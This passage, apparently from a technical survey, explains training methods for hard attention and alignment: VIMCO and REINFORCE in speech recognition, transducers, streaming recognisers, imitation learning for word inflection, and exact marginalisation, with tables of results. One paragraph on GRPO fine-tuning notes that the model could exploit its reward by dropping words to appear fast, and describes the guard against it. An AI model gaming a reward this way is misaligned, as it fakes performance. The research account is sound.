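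The other way to raise the bound is to put more samples inside the logarithm. Mnih and Rezende (2016), in *Variational Inference for Monte Carlo Objectives*, study the bound

L = average of log [ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K) / K ]

where K is the number of samples. It gets closer to the log-likelihood as K grows. With a single sample, every draw must explain the correct output well, or the logarithm becomes very negative. With several, one good draw is enough. The table shows both effects in the three-token example.

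| How the program draws tokens | Samples | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| From the selector (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 1 | −2.42 |
| From the selector | 2 | −2.16 |
| From the selector | 10 | −1.66 |
| From a rough inference network (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | 1 | −1.60 |
| From the best inference network (0.16, 0.82, 0.02) | 1 | −1.51 |
| True log-likelihood | | −1.51 |

In this example, one sample from a rough inference network is worth more than ten from the selector.

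### Giving each sample its own credit

Averaging several samples inside one logarithm creates a new difficulty, because the plain policy gradient then gives them all the same weight. Suppose the program draws three tokens from the selector, and they give the correct word probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The average is 0.333, and its logarithm is −1.10. The gradient of every draw is multiplied by −1.10, whether the token was useful or not. The estimate is still correct on average, but very noisy.

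VIMCO, a method by Mnih and Rezende, gives each draw its own baseline. The baseline is what the logarithm would have been if that draw's weight were replaced by the geometric mean of the other draws' weights. The draw's credit is the actual logarithm minus this baseline. In the example, the useful draw gets +1.90 and each of the others gets −0.15. The baseline does not bias the gradient, because it depends only on the other draws, and it requires no extra parameters and almost no extra computation.

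In speech recognition, sampled alignments are hard to compare at the same step because they may have output different numbers of symbols. If one has output eight of ten symbols and another only two, the slower one still has most of its losses to come, so its remaining reward looks worse even if its timing is just as good. Lawson and colleagues therefore introduced a temporal baseline, which compares an alignment's remaining reward with that of the other samples from the point where they had output the same number of symbols.

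They compared VIMCO with REINFORCE, which draws its samples from the selector, and with NVIL, an earlier method by Mnih and Gregor that has an inference network but only one sample inside the logarithm. The table gives phoneme error rates on clean TIMIT recordings, averaged over three runs. The ordinary baseline uses the other samples without matching the number of symbols.

| Training method | Ordinary baseline | Temporal baseline |
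|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| NVIL | 21.1 | 21.4 |
| VIMCO | 20.0 | 20.0 |

With the temporal baseline, REINFORCE does as well as VIMCO, so the inference network did not improve accuracy on this task. However, both methods that used an inference network needed far fewer training steps. All of these results are still worse than CTC's 19.6%.

### Mixed voices

Lawson and colleagues then made the task harder by mixing a second voice, of the opposite sex, into each recording at 50%, 25% or 10% of its original volume. The model had to transcribe only the first speaker. All three sampling methods in this table use the temporal baseline. The transducer is a descendant of CTC and, like CTC, sums over alignments.

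| Method | Second voice at 50% | At 25% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 43.8 | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| Transducer | 48.9 | 32.2 | 25.7 |
| REINFORCE | 43.5 | 31.6 | 25.6 |
| VIMCO | 41.7 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| NVIL | 74.3 | 71.9 | 54.9 |

VIMCO had the lowest error throughout, and its lead over REINFORCE grew from 0.4 to 1.8 points as the second voice got louder. The lead is modest, and at the highest volume REINFORCE did better with the ordinary baseline (42.9% error), which reduces VIMCO's lead to 1.2 points.

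Lawson and colleagues attribute the pattern to the samples each method learns from. On clean speech, only a few alignments fit the transcript and the selector samples them easily, so REINFORCE and VIMCO learn from nearly the same samples. With two voices, the selector is less certain when to output a symbol, so it spreads its samples over many alignments and the gradient gets noisier. The inference network is given the correct symbol, so its samples stay close to the good alignments.

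NVIL also has an inference network, yet its errors were above 50% at every volume. Lawson and colleagues report that only one of its runs did reasonably well, but do not say why. One possible reason is that NVIL uses a single sample. Mnih and Rezende point out that a one-sample bound heavily penalises any draw that explains the output poorly, and on a hard task most draws explain it poorly early in training.

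The training method also changed the alignments. Models trained with REINFORCE output symbols later than models trained with VIMCO, and Lawson and colleagues presume this is because REINFORCE needed more information during learning. The time at which a model outputs a symbol therefore depends partly on how it was trained, not only on its design and the recording.

### Averaging over the stopping places

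Raffel and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning and found no version that worked reliably across their tasks. Their model, which scans the input from left to right and stops at one position per symbol, trains without sampling. For each position, the network computes a probability of stopping there. Suppose there are three positions and each of these probabilities is 0.5. The scan for the first symbol then stops at positions 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and passes all three with probability 0.125. The scan for the second symbol starts where the first scan stopped. It reaches position 2 if the first scan stopped at position 1 and the second passes that position, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5, or if the first scan stopped at position 2, which has probability 0.25. The second scan therefore reaches position 2 with probability 0.5 and stops there with probability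 0.25. The training program computes all these probabilities exactly, uses them as weights in a weighted sum of the inputs, and trains the model by backpropagation. After training, the model stops at the first position whose stopping probability exceeds 0.5.

The model blends its input during training but selects from it afterwards, and the two match only if the stopping probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Raffel and colleagues encourage this by adding random noise to the scores, so that only extreme scores give a dependable result. On the *Wall Street Journal* sentences, the word error rate was 17.4% with hard selection, 16.5% when the model kept blending, and 16.0% for the same network with ordinary soft attention. Live transcription therefore raised the error rate by 1.4 points compared with soft attention. The 27.0% of Luo and colleagues came from a very different network, so the gap between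 the two hard-attention results does not measure the training methods alone. On TIMIT the result was 20.4%, but Raffel and colleagues consider the dataset too small to show that any one approach is best.

### Why the transducer can sum over alignments

CTC predates all of these systems. For each slice of sound, the network outputs either a symbol or a null, which adds nothing to the transcript. Many sequences of symbols and nulls reduce to the same transcript, and CTC trains the network to maximize the sum of their probabilities. *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2012) points out that CTC cannot produce a transcript longer than its input and does not model how the output symbols depend on one another.

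His transducer removes both. One network reads the sound and another reads the symbols output so far, and the model combines a vector from each to compute the probability of each possible next symbol and of the null. After a null, the model moves to the next slice of sound, while after a symbol it stays on the same slice and moves to the next position in the transcript.

With 100 slices and 10 symbols, there are about 43 trillion alignments, but the transducer has to evaluate only 1,100 combinations of slice and position in the transcript. This works because the next step depends only on the current combination and not on the route that led to it. *Streaming Speech-to-Text Translation with a SpeechLLM* (2026) points out that the part that reads the symbols receives no information about the waiting steps. In the model of Luo and colleagues, the next step does depend on the route, because a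 single recurrent network receives both the sound and its own past decisions. Two alignments that have output the same five symbols by step 40 leave that network in different states, so their continuations have to be computed separately. The sum over all alignments is then too large to compute exactly, so the model was trained by sampling.

### Streaming recognisers in 2025 and 2026

The industry has mostly settled on the transducer for live (streaming) transcription. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) describes it as naturally suited to streaming because its alignment only moves forward, and Teo, Moriya and Mimura call it the standard model for streaming in *Chunkwise Aligners for Streaming Speech Recognition* (2026). *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) lists it with CTC and soft-attention models as one of the dominant families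 in speech recognition generally.

Its main drawback is memory use. Training requires a probability for every symbol in the vocabulary at every combination of slice and transcript position. For a ten-second recording with 250 slices, 34 word pieces and a vocabulary of 1,000, that is about 8.5 million probabilities.

In *Chunk-wise Attention Transducers for Fast and Accurate Streaming Speech-to-Text*, Xu, Bataev and colleagues (2026) let the transducer move through chunks of 12 slices, or 960 milliseconds, with soft attention inside each chunk. The model therefore sums over far fewer alignments. Peak memory fell by 46%, and the word error rate on clean English recordings fell from 3.01% to 2.82%. The gain was larger in translation from English speech to German text, where word order differs. There, the BLEU score rose from 29.4 to 32.3.

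Teo and colleagues drop the sum. They rely on forced alignment, in which a separate program uses the correct transcript to mark when each word occurs in a recording. Each symbol then belongs to a known chunk, and the model learns through ordinary supervised training what to output and when to move to the next chunk. For the ten-second recording above, this takes about 34,000 numbers instead of 8.5 million. When both models had access to whole recordings, the new one matched the transducer's 2.2% word error rate on clean speech, was 0.1 points worse on harder speech, and ran two and a half times as fast.

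A chunk-based system by Jaitly and colleagues was an early sign that a network could learn when to output a symbol. Lawson and colleagues list its error on TIMIT as 20.8% when it found its own alignments and 19.8% when it trained on alignments from elsewhere.

Large language models that accept sound now use the same kind of supervision. Zheng (2026), in *Look Less, Hear Better*, calls delayed streams modeling the dominant method for making them transcribe speech as it arrives. The method places sound and text on one time axis and shifts the text later by a fixed delay (*Factorized Delayed Streams Modeling for LLM-based Streaming ASR*, 2026). Voxtral Realtime, an open model from Mistral with 4.4 billion parameters, outputs one token for every 80 milliseconds of sound, either a piece of a word or a symbol for waiting. It is trained to wait until a word is over and the delay has passed, and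 then to write the word. The word timestamps in the training data therefore largely fix the timing in advance, although *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) describes the timing as learned end to end.

At a delay of 480 milliseconds, the model had a word error rate of 8.47% on short English recordings, against 8.39% for Whisper, a widely used system that receives the whole recording before transcribing it. Nemotron Streaming, a transducer, had 9.59% at 560 milliseconds. On long recordings, the gap between the model and Nemotron was much wider, at 7.73% against 14.29%. These systems also differ in size and training data, so the results do not isolate the effect of the alignment method.

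Only the timing is a hard decision here. Voxtral's decoder applies soft attention to the last 8,192 tokens, almost eleven minutes of sound, so the time at which it outputs a word is very weak evidence of which sounds it used.

### The policy gradient returns

A fixed schedule has its own drawback, because the model must withhold a word until the prescribed moment even if it could have recognised the word earlier. Zheng measured the time from the end of each spoken word to the moment when Voxtral Realtime finished writing it. At a nominal delay of 80 milliseconds, the median time was 770 milliseconds.

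To let the model find better output times, Zheng first fine-tuned it on a fixed schedule and then trained it with GRPO, the policy-gradient method behind DeepEyes. The reward is the share of words the model gets right, minus a penalty for lateness relative to other attempts at the same recording. The model could again exploit the reward by leaving words out, because delay can be measured only for correctly recognised words, so writing just a few easy words quickly would make it look fast. Zheng therefore applies the lateness term only to attempts that get enough words right.

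| Nominal delay 480 ms | Word error rate | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Realtime | 8.31% | 1.17 s |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 8.24% | 1.15 s |
| After GRPO | 7.84% | 1.04 s |

This took 5,000 steps, whereas the network of Luo and colleagues needed 100,000 updates before it learned anything. Supervised training had already taught Zheng's model when to output words, so it never had to find a sensible alignment by chance.

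The role of the lateness penalty is less clear. In the best run its weight was 0.01, so the difference between the slowest and fastest attempts affected the reward no more than one percentage point of word error would. Zheng tried heavier penalties but reports no run without one, so the reward for accuracy alone may explain some of the improvement, perhaps even in speed.

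## Word inflection: copying the choices of an expert

In imitation learning, an expert supplies useful selections, so the selector does not have to search for them as it does with a policy gradient. Imitation learning suits word inflection, the task of producing the right form of a word from its dictionary form and a grammatical description. For example, "walk" plus "past" gives "walked".

### The task and its data

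English words take few endings, so inflection looks easier in English than it is in most languages. Cotterell, Kirov and colleagues (2017), in *CoNLL-SIGMORPHON 2017 Shared Task*, cite a database in which 80% of the world's languages mark tense on the verb and 65% mark grammatical case. They ran a competition covering 52 languages, including Navajo, Basque and Haida. Each example has a dictionary form, a grammatical description and the inflected form. For instance, the German "aufbauen" (to build up), marked as second person singular present, becomes "baust auf".

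Competitors trained each system on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples per language, and the organisers tested it on 1,000 other forms. The main score is accuracy, the share of forms the system gets exactly right, averaged over the languages. The training examples tend to be the more frequent words, so a system has to generalise to rarer ones.

### A pointer that only moves forward

The letters of an inflected word usually appear in the same order as in the dictionary form. Aharoni and Goldberg (2016), in *Morphological Inflection Generation with Hard Monotonic Attention*, built this regularity into a network. A pointer starts at the first letter of the input, and the decoder receives only the vector of the letter under the pointer, together with the grammatical description and its own previous output. At each step it either writes a letter or moves the pointer one place forward. To write "walked",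 it outputs

w, step, a, step, l, step, k, e, d, step

The pointer cannot move back. In "aufbauen", it passes "auf" before it reaches the letters of "baust", so the network has to write the final "auf" without pointing at the letters of "auf". It can still do so because the encoder reads the word in both directions, and the decoder's state carries information from the letters the pointer has passed.

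This design needs no scores for the other letters, so it writes "walked" in ten actions. Soft attention would compute 24 scores, one for each of the four input letters at each of the six output letters.

Aharoni and Goldberg trained the network in three stages. A separate program, the aligner, first pairs the letters of each dictionary form with those of its inflected form, favouring pairs that occur often elsewhere in the data. It can leave letters on either side unpaired. A simple procedure then converts each alignment into a script of letters and steps like the one above. Finally, the network learns to predict the next action in the script, as a language model learns to predict the next word.

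### What an expert's choice is worth

In the three-token example, the selector gives token 2 a probability of 0.2. If the expert chooses token 2, the selector can be trained by ordinary classification with token 2 as the label. The loss is −log 0.2 = 1.61, and the derivative of the log-probability with respect to token 2's score is 0.8, the same as when the policy gradient drew token 2. Here the derivative has no sampling noise, because the training program does not draw a token at random.

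However, the selector can be no better than the expert. If the expert chose token 1, the derivatives would be +0.3 for token 1's score and −0.2 for token 2's, so training would steadily move the selector away from the useful token, with no reward to reveal the mistake.

Aharoni and Goldberg compared their model with their own soft-attention model on three datasets. Each score is the accuracy of five networks that vote on the output.

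| Data | Training examples | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| German verbs | 500 per type of inflection | 89.4 | 87.0 |
| Wiktionary, five languages | up to 360,000 per language | 96.6 | 95.7 |
| 2016 competition, ten languages | about 12,800 per language | 95.6 | 96.3 |

Hard attention shows its clearest gain on the smallest dataset, where both models did about equally well on the words they had trained on, but the soft-attention model did worse on new words. The hard-attention model can only move forward through the input, so it has fewer wrong patterns to learn.

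On the 2016 data, hard attention led in Russian, German and Spanish, but by less than 0.1 points. Soft attention led in the other seven languages, by 1.4 points in Turkish and 2.4 in Navajo. Aharoni and Goldberg attribute soft attention's lead to patterns such as vowel harmony, in which the vowels of an ending depend on vowels earlier in the word. Soft attention can directly combine the distant letters that these patterns link.

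### Many scripts for one word

The script for "walked" contains six letters and four steps. Any order that keeps the letters in sequence produces the same word, so there are 210 correct scripts. Training on one of them penalizes the network for producing any of the other 209.

Some of these alternatives are wasteful, but others are as good as the script. To turn German "flog" (flew) into "fliege", for example, the network has to replace "o" with "ie". It can delete the "o" before writing "ie", after writing it, or between the two letters. The aligner picks one of these orders arbitrarily.

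The same ambiguity affects the trained model, because it searches for the most probable script rather than the most probable word. Suppose one word has a single script with probability 0.4, and another has two scripts with probability 0.25 each. The second word is more probable, but the model outputs the first. Aharoni and Goldberg acknowledge this and say that summing the probabilities of all the scripts would be computationally challenging, although later systems for spelling and translation did so for forward-only alignments.

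The aligner also makes mistakes, and it gets no feedback on whether its alignments help the network. In *Imitation Learning for Neural Morphological String Transduction*, Makarov and Clematide (2018) report that changing the aligner can greatly improve accuracy.

### States the script never covers

A script contains only correct actions, so during training the network always predicts the next action after a correct beginning. In use, it has to continue from its own output. If it writes a wrong letter, it reaches a state that appeared in no training example, and it may make more mistakes.

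Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how the expected number of mistakes can grow as fast as T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the probability of a mistake in the states that the expert visits. In the worst case, the learner never recovers, so every action after its first mistake is also wrong. With ε = 0.01, such a learner makes 0.53 mistakes on average in 10 steps and 37 in 100 steps. If each mistake had no effect on the next, the averages would be 0.1 and 1.

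More demonstrations do not necessarily help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game by copying a human player. Adding laps did not reduce the number of falls off the track, because the player's laps were all very similar and did not show how to recover. They had the same problem with Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the learner, which often ended up right against one, had no example to copy and got stuck.

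### Asking the expert in the learner's own states

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then plays by itself while the training program records each state it reaches and the action the expert would take there. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. Early on, the expert can also take some of the actions, so that a poor learner does not spend all its time in hopeless states.

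This requires an expert policy rather than just a script. The policy can give the best action from any state the learner reaches, including states the expert would never reach.

After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. DAgger also improved handwriting recognition, which is closer to inflection because the learner outputs one letter after another. A model that classified each letter separately got 82% of the letters right. Adding the previous letter as an input raised this to 83.6% when training always supplied the correct letter, and to 85.5% with DAgger, which trained with the classifier's own guesses for the previous letter.

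The guarantee for DAgger replaces T²ε with uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can repair any mistake in a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake cannot be repaired, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than T²ε.

Later work has weakened the case for querying the expert. Foster, Block and Misra prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that plain imitation avoids the quadratic growth when the expert always acts the same way in the same state and the learner shares its parameters across steps, trains on the logarithmic loss, and can represent the expert's behaviour. Under these conditions, and without further assumptions, no method that queries the expert can do better with the same number of demonstrations. Aharoni and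 Goldberg's network shares its parameters across steps and trains on the logarithmic loss, so the worst-case argument is probably too pessimistic for it.

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, reply that the comparison depends on how one counts the expert's work. Foster and colleagues count whole demonstrations. If the work is counted per state, questioning the expert provably beats plain imitation, provided that answering a question takes not much more effort than one step of a demonstration and that the expert can recover from mistakes with little loss. In simulated robot tasks with 1,000 steps, Li and Zhang's method often needed far fewer labelled states than plain imitation, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

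Inflection meets only part of this condition. The expert can be a short program, so its answers take computing time but no human work. The network can recover from some mistakes. If it moves past the "l" of "walk" too early, it can still write the "l" and finish "walked" correctly. But no action erases a wrong letter from the output, and the accuracy score counts a nearly correct word as wrong.

### How Makarov and Clematide trained on every good action

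Makarov and Clematide replaced the aligner's script with an expert policy. Their network chooses among three kinds of action:

- Copy writes the input letter under the pointer and moves the pointer forward.
- Insert writes a letter of the network's choice and leaves the pointer where it is.
- Delete moves the pointer forward without writing anything.

Copying helps when there is little data, because the network does not have to learn separately how to reproduce each letter of the alphabet.

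For each training word, the program first runs the network from the beginning. At each step it follows either an action that is optimal according to the expert or one drawn at random from the network's probabilities. It follows the expert less often as training goes on. This stage, called roll-in, produces a series of states, some of which contain the network's mistakes.

In the next stage, roll-out, the program tries every possible action from each state and completes the word, either with the expert's help or by letting the network continue. It then gives the complete sequence of actions a loss:

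loss = 5 × edit distance + edit cost

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the network's word into the correct one. The edit cost is the number of insertions and deletions the network made while producing its word, not counting copies.

The factor of 5 on the edit distance keeps the network from leaving a word wrong just to make fewer edits. To turn "run" into "ran", the network has to delete "u" and insert "a", which adds 2 to the loss. Copying "run" unchanged adds nothing for edits but leaves an edit distance of 1. If the factor were 1, the wrong word would have the lower loss, 1 against 2. With a factor of 5, the wrong word has a loss of 5, against 2 for the correct one.

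The regret of an action is its loss minus the loss of the best action available in the same state. In Makarov and Clematide's example, the network should turn "walk" into "walked" but has written "wad", and the pointer is on "l". The table shows three possible actions, assuming the expert completes the word.

| Next action | Resulting word | Edit distance | Edit cost | Loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
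| Copy "l" | wadlked | 1 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Delete "l" | wadked | 1 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Insert "l" | wadlked | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 |

The expert still returns copy. The "d" can't be removed, and continuing as if it weren't there gets as close as possible to "walked" with the least editing. A script from an aligner gives no action for this state, because it never contains "wad".

Roll-outs take a lot of computation. With an alphabet of 26 letters there are 28 possible actions in each state, so even "walked", which takes six actions, needs 168 completions. Makarov and Clematide avoid most of them by giving any action that increases the edit distance a regret of 5, without completing the word. At the start of "walked", this leaves only three actions to examine: copying, inserting or deleting the "w".

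The network then trains on all zero-regret actions at once. The loss for a state is the negative logarithm of their total probability. In "flog", once the network has copied "fl", inserting "i" and deleting "o" are equally good. If the network gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the loss is −log 0.9 = 0.11. Training on a fixed script that required the insertion would give a loss of 0.69 and lower the probability of the deletion.

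### Why edit distance alone taught the network little

Makarov and Clematide first tried a loss with only the edit distance, and the networks did not learn much. With copying allowed, there are 398 ways to turn "walk" into "walked", and all of them have an edit distance of zero. One of them deletes "walk" and then inserts all six letters of "walked".

With edit distance alone, copying, inserting and deleting the "w" all have zero regret at the first step, because each can still lead to the correct word. The loss rules out wrong letters but doesn't guide the pointer. With the edit cost added, four copies and two insertions cost 2, while deleting everything costs 10. Inserting or deleting the "w" then has a regret of 2, so only copying is optimal. The edit cost therefore guides the pointer as an aligner would, but in every state, including those that contain mistakes.

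### Scores with little data and with more

The main comparison used the 2017 competition data and included minimum risk training, a relative of the policy gradient that samples several complete outputs for each word and makes those with a low edit distance more likely. This method requires a network already trained on the aligner's scripts, whereas imitation trains one from scratch. All scores are accuracies of five networks combined, averaged over the 52 languages.

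| Training method | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Aligner's script, without copying | 31.5 | 80.2 |
| Aligner's script, with copying | 48.8 | 81.0 |
| Minimum risk training | 49.9 | 82.9 |
| Imitation, expert completes every word | 50.3 | 82.6 |
| Imitation, expert or network completes it | 51.6 | 83.8 |
| The same, with regrets as extra penalties | 50.6 | 84.0 |

With 100 examples, most of the improvement comes from the copy action, not from the training method. With 1,000 examples, the best imitation model scores 3.0 points above the aligner's script and 1.1 points above minimum risk training. The test sets contain about 52,000 words, so 1.1 points is roughly 570 words.

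Imitation beat minimum risk training at 1,000 examples only when the network itself completed some of the words. The expert completes every word perfectly, so regrets based on its completions reflect only the error caused by the action itself. When the network completes a word, the regret also reflects the mistakes the network tends to make next.

Makarov and Clematide also tried minimum risk training with a loss that included the edit cost, and it did no better (82.7). This suggests that much of the advantage comes from judging each action separately instead of giving every action in a sequence credit for the final word. It is harder to tell how much the network gained from training in states reached by its own mistakes, because no imitation model in the comparison trained only in states that the expert would reach.

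The gains were largest in languages with complicated word forms, such as Navajo and the Semitic and Uralic languages, and smallest in Romance and Germanic languages. In the reverse task, finding the dictionary form of an inflected word, the imitation model scored 97.4% and a copy-free model trained on the aligner's scripts scored 97.7%. That task comes with no grammatical description, and Makarov and Clematide point out that the network could adjust its alignment to one only in inflection.

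On the 2016 data, with about 12,800 examples per language, imitation reached 96.2%, up from 95.3% with the aligner's scripts. The soft-attention model of Aharoni and Goldberg had reached 96.3%. The two models were nearly tied overall but differed widely on some languages. When the expert completed every word, imitation scored 99.3% on Hungarian, compared with 97.0% for soft attention, but only 96.5% on Arabic, where soft attention scored 99.3%. Arabic changes vowels inside the word, so a copying model has less to copy.

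Mager, Çetinoğlu and Kann (2020), in *Tackling the Low-resource Challenge for Canonical Segmentation*, found a similar pattern when they applied the imitation-trained model to splitting words into their original parts ("collision" into "collide" and "ion"). They tested it on two Mexican languages, Tepehua and the nearly extinct Popoluca. With 100 training words, it got 37.4% right in Popoluca and 28.4% in Tepehua, while soft attention got 13.2% and 4.1%. With 8,000 words of English, German or Indonesian, soft attention was ahead by 0.9 to 3.3 points.

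The forward-only pointer is thus most useful when data are scarce, and soft attention has remained a standard choice for inflection. *Mind Your Moras* (2026), a study of Japanese inflection, uses two models, one from the 2020 competition and one from the 2023 competition. Both are letter-by-letter Transformers, and the 2020 model uses standard attention.

### When there is an expert to ask

The expert for inflection is easy to build and requires no knowledge of grammar. The training program has the correct word, the loss depends only on the letters written and the edits made, and a few lines of code can find the way to finish with the lowest loss from any state.

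The captioning system of Xu and colleagues had no such expert. Its training data contain captions but do not record which region of the photograph each word came from. People can draw boxes around the objects, as they did for Liu and colleagues, but this provides a script rather than an expert policy. The boxes do not show which region is best to select after the model has written a word that no human captioner used. Forced alignment in speech recognition also provides only a script, which does not cover what to do after a mistake.

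Another model can sometimes serve as the expert. For example, a selector for long texts can imitate a soft-attention model. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, used a 30-billion-parameter language model to teach smaller ones to fix software bugs. At each turn, either the teacher or the student acts, and the teacher acts less often over time. Whichever one acts, the student trains on the action the teacher would have taken.

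On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, the 4-billion-parameter student solved 27.3% and the 8-billion-parameter student 29.8%. These scores are 3.9 and 3.6 points above those of on-policy distillation, the best of the other training methods tested. In on-policy distillation, the student always acts and the teacher scores its words. The teacher is a weaker expert than the one for inflection because its action is not guaranteed to be the best, especially after the student has made mistakes. The method also needs the teacher's answer at every turn, which takes far more computation than running a short program.

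### What the action record shows

For each inflected word, parts of the record of the network's actions are completely reliable. They show where the pointer was when the network copied or inserted a letter, and a copied letter always came from the input position under the pointer.

The record does not show why the network inserted a letter. In "walked", the pointer has reached the end of "walk" when the network inserts "e" and "d", but the network inserts them because of the grammatical description, which the decoder receives at every step. The vector under the pointer also reflects the rest of the input, as in the system of Bahdanau and colleagues. So when a Turkish ending matches a vowel earlier in the word, the record shows the ending but not its dependence on that vowel.

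Aharoni and Goldberg compared their model's alignments with those of soft attention. Turning "flog" into "fliege", their model replaced "o" with "ie", as a linguist would expect. The soft-attention model linked the "i" to the "o" but the following "eg" to the "g". The hard-attention alignment may not be a better explanation of how the network arrived at the word. The network had trained on the output of an aligner that pairs letters in just this way, so its alignment may mainly reflect that training. The imitation-trained model has the same limitation, because the edit cost rewards short, orderly records regardless of how the network computes its choices. When several records have the same cost, as with the order of deleting "o" and inserting "ie", it isn't meaningful which one appears.

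A finite-state transducer gives a fuller account. It has a fixed list of states, and its current state and the next input letter determine what it writes and which state comes next. Experts can write one by hand, but covering the basic inflection of a language takes about 40 hours. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) instead extract one from a trained network. They align the letters with a separate program, train a small recurrent network on the result, group the network's internal states into clusters, and turn each cluster into a state of the transducer.

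Readers can trace each letter the transducer writes to a rule, so the rules accurately explain its output, though not necessarily that of the network it came from. On test words in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, the extracted transducer matched the handwritten one at 86.5% accuracy. The handwritten transducer scored 100% in both Akan, spoken in Ghana, and Swahili, while the extracted one scored 97.5% in Akan and 52.6% in Swahili.

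## Spelling and translation: summing over every selection instead of sampling

Exact marginalisation uses backpropagation to train the whole network on the sum over every possible selection, so it needs neither an expert nor samples. The transducer computes such a sum for alignments that only move forward. Wu and colleagues found a way to compute it for selectors that can jump anywhere in the input, and tested the method on tasks that turn one string of letters into another.

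### From ten trillion alignments to 200 products

For output symbol i, let aⱼ(i) be the probability that the selector picks input position j, and let pⱼ(i) be the probability that the decoder gives the correct symbol after reading the vector at position j. Both also depend on the input and on the symbols output so far. The product of these probabilities over all the output symbols is one alignment's contribution to the total, and with |x| inputs and |y| outputs there are |x|^|y| alignments.

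Write cⱼ(i) for aⱼ(i) × pⱼ(i). With two inputs and two outputs, the sum over the four alignments factors like any product of brackets in school algebra:

c₁(1)c₁(2) + c₁(1)c₂(2) + c₂(1)c₁(2) + c₂(1)c₂(2) = [c₁(1) + c₂(1)] × [c₁(2) + c₂(2)]

In general, the probability of the output is a product with one bracket per output symbol, and each bracket has one term per input symbol:

p(y) = Πᵢ [ a₁(i)p₁(i) + a₂(i)p₂(i) + … + aₙ(i)pₙ(i) ]

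In the three-token example, the bracket for the word is its total probability, 0.22. Suppose that for the next word the selector's probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and the decoder's are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Its bracket is 0.52, so the probability of both words is 0.22 × 0.52 ≈ 0.114. Adding the nine alignments one by one gives the same number. With 20 inputs and 10 outputs, the program computes 200 terms instead of about ten trillion.

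The factoring works only if the bracket for the later word is the same whichever token the model selected for the earlier one. This holds in the network of Wu and colleagues because the decoder's state depends only on the symbols output so far. During training these come from the correct output, so they are the same for every alignment. The model uses each selected vector to predict only one symbol.

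Wu and colleagues trace the rearrangement to IBM Model 1, a statistical translation model from 1993, long before neural attention, and remark that recent researchers on hard attention had forgotten it. IBM Model 1 gave every alignment the same probability and predicted each output word from its aligned input word alone. In the neural version, both the selection and the prediction can depend on all previous output.

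### Averaging predictions instead of vectors

Let f be the part of the decoder that turns a vector into a probability for the correct symbol. Soft attention and exactly summed hard attention then differ only in where they take the average:

soft: p = f(a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ)

hard: p = a₁f(h₁) + a₂f(h₂) + … + aₙf(hₙ)

Soft attention averages the vectors and makes one prediction, while the hard model makes a prediction from each vector and averages the predictions. Both have the same parameters.

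The results differ because f is curved. In the three-token example, suppose the decoder computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and turns it into a probability with the logistic function, the two-option version of softmax. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 correspond to sums of 2.20 and −2.94. Soft attention blends these sums to −1.92, which gives the correct word a probability of 0.13, while averaging the predictions gives 0.22.

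Deng, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention*, prove that the gap is at most the maximum curvature of f. The gap is zero when the selector puts all its probability on one position. They report that soft attention often becomes sharper during training, which may be why it approximates the exact sum well in practice.

An exactly summed model is "hard" only in that it computes each position's prediction from one vector. When generating output, it still averages the predictions from all positions instead of selecting one.

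### A gradient without sampling noise

The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the score of token 2 is

a₂p₂ / (a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + a₃p₃) − a₂ = 0.18 / 0.22 − 0.20 = 0.82 − 0.20 = 0.62

The fraction is token 2's posterior, its probability given the correct answer. Each token's gradient is its posterior minus the selector's probability for it. For tokens 1 and 3, the gradients are 0.16 − 0.70 = −0.54 and 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08.

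The policy gradient for token 2 averaged 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.69 per sample even after subtracting the mean reward. The exact gradient is always 0.62. The policy gradient's average differs from this because it estimates the gradient of the lower bound instead of the log-likelihood.

The exact sum resembles imitation learning, except that the posterior replaces the expert's label and comes from the model's own decoder. Relying on the decoder is a weakness early in training. If an untrained decoder predicts the symbol equally well from every token, the posterior equals the selector's probabilities, and the selector gets no gradient until the decoder learns to tell the tokens apart.

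The decoder also benefits, because the posterior weights its training on each token. In the example, token 2 gets 82% of the weight, whereas sampling from the selector would train the decoder on token 2 only one time in five.

### One network trained in two ways

Wu and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks. The first converts spelling into pronunciation, such as "action" into its five phonemes. The second is transliteration, which writes a name in a different script, such as "Aachen" in Korean. The third is inflection in 51 languages, using the largest training sets from the 2017 competition.

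To isolate the effect of the training method, Wu and colleagues trained the same hard-attention network once with the exact sum and once with REINFORCE. The REINFORCE version drew four positions per output symbol and used a moving-average baseline like that of Xu and colleagues. The soft-attention model had the same number of parameters, about 8.6 million. The table gives percentages, and lower is better for pronunciation. The transliteration scores come from development data (examples set aside for tuning) because the team had no access to the test set.

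| | Pronunciation, words wrong | Transliteration, names right | Inflection, words right |
|---|---|---|---|
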